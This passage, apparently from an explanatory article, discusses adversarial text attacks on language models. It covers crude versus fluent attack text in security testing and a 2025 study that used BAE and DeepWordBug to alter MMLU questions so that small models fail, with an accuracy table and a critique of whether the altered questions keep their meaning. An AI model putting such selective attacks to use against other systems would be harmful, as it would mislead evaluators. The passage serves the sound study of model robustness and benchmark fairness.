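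The two sides disagree mostly because they have different attackers in mind. Someone who posts abuse needs readers to understand it, while someone who sends a phishing email needs readers to trust it. A security test should include crude text in both cases, because it is easy to produce and sometimes works, and add fluent text when the attack depends on the reader's trust. It should report results for crude and fluent text separately.

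### Altered questions in language-model benchmarks

A test of whether a model understands ordinary language can't use crude text such as "foo lish", because a model could understand ordinary language and still fail on it.

In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) altered 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They changed the questions and instructions but not the answers. The three models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024. The table shows the accuracy of all three after BAE altered the questions to mislead one of them.

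| Model that BAE tried to mislead | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 69% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 47% | 64% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 53% | 69% |
| Qwen2-7B | 51% | 60% | 52% |

Qwen leads on the original questions but falls eight points behind Llama on the set built to mislead Qwen. A single altered version of a benchmark can therefore favour one model over another. Attacking each model separately gives a fairer comparison. Llama then scores 53%, Qwen 52% and Mistral 47%, so Qwen still loses its lead. Misspellings from DeepWordBug do less damage, leaving Qwen at 59% and Llama at 61%.

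The drops count as errors only if the altered questions still have the same answers. Dubrovsky and colleagues say the changes preserve meaning and rely on automatic constraints to ensure this. But BAE often changes the meaning, and some of the changes here put words such as "altitude" into technical questions where they didn't belong. The risk is especially high for knowledge questions, where replacing one word can change the answer, as in "Which planet is the largest?" and "Which planet is the smallest?"

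A second version of the attack gives some indirect evidence that the altered questions keep their correct answers. It accepts a change only if the target model fails and the other two still answer correctly. With Mistral as the target, Mistral's accuracy fell to 46%, while Qwen's stayed at 74% and Llama's rose to 71%. If the changes had altered the correct answers, the other two models' accuracy should have fallen too. However, they may have answered correctly because the original questions were in their training data, a possibility the researchers raise about MMLU in general. People who know the subject would need to answer a sample of the altered questions before the drop could be treated as a failure of understanding.
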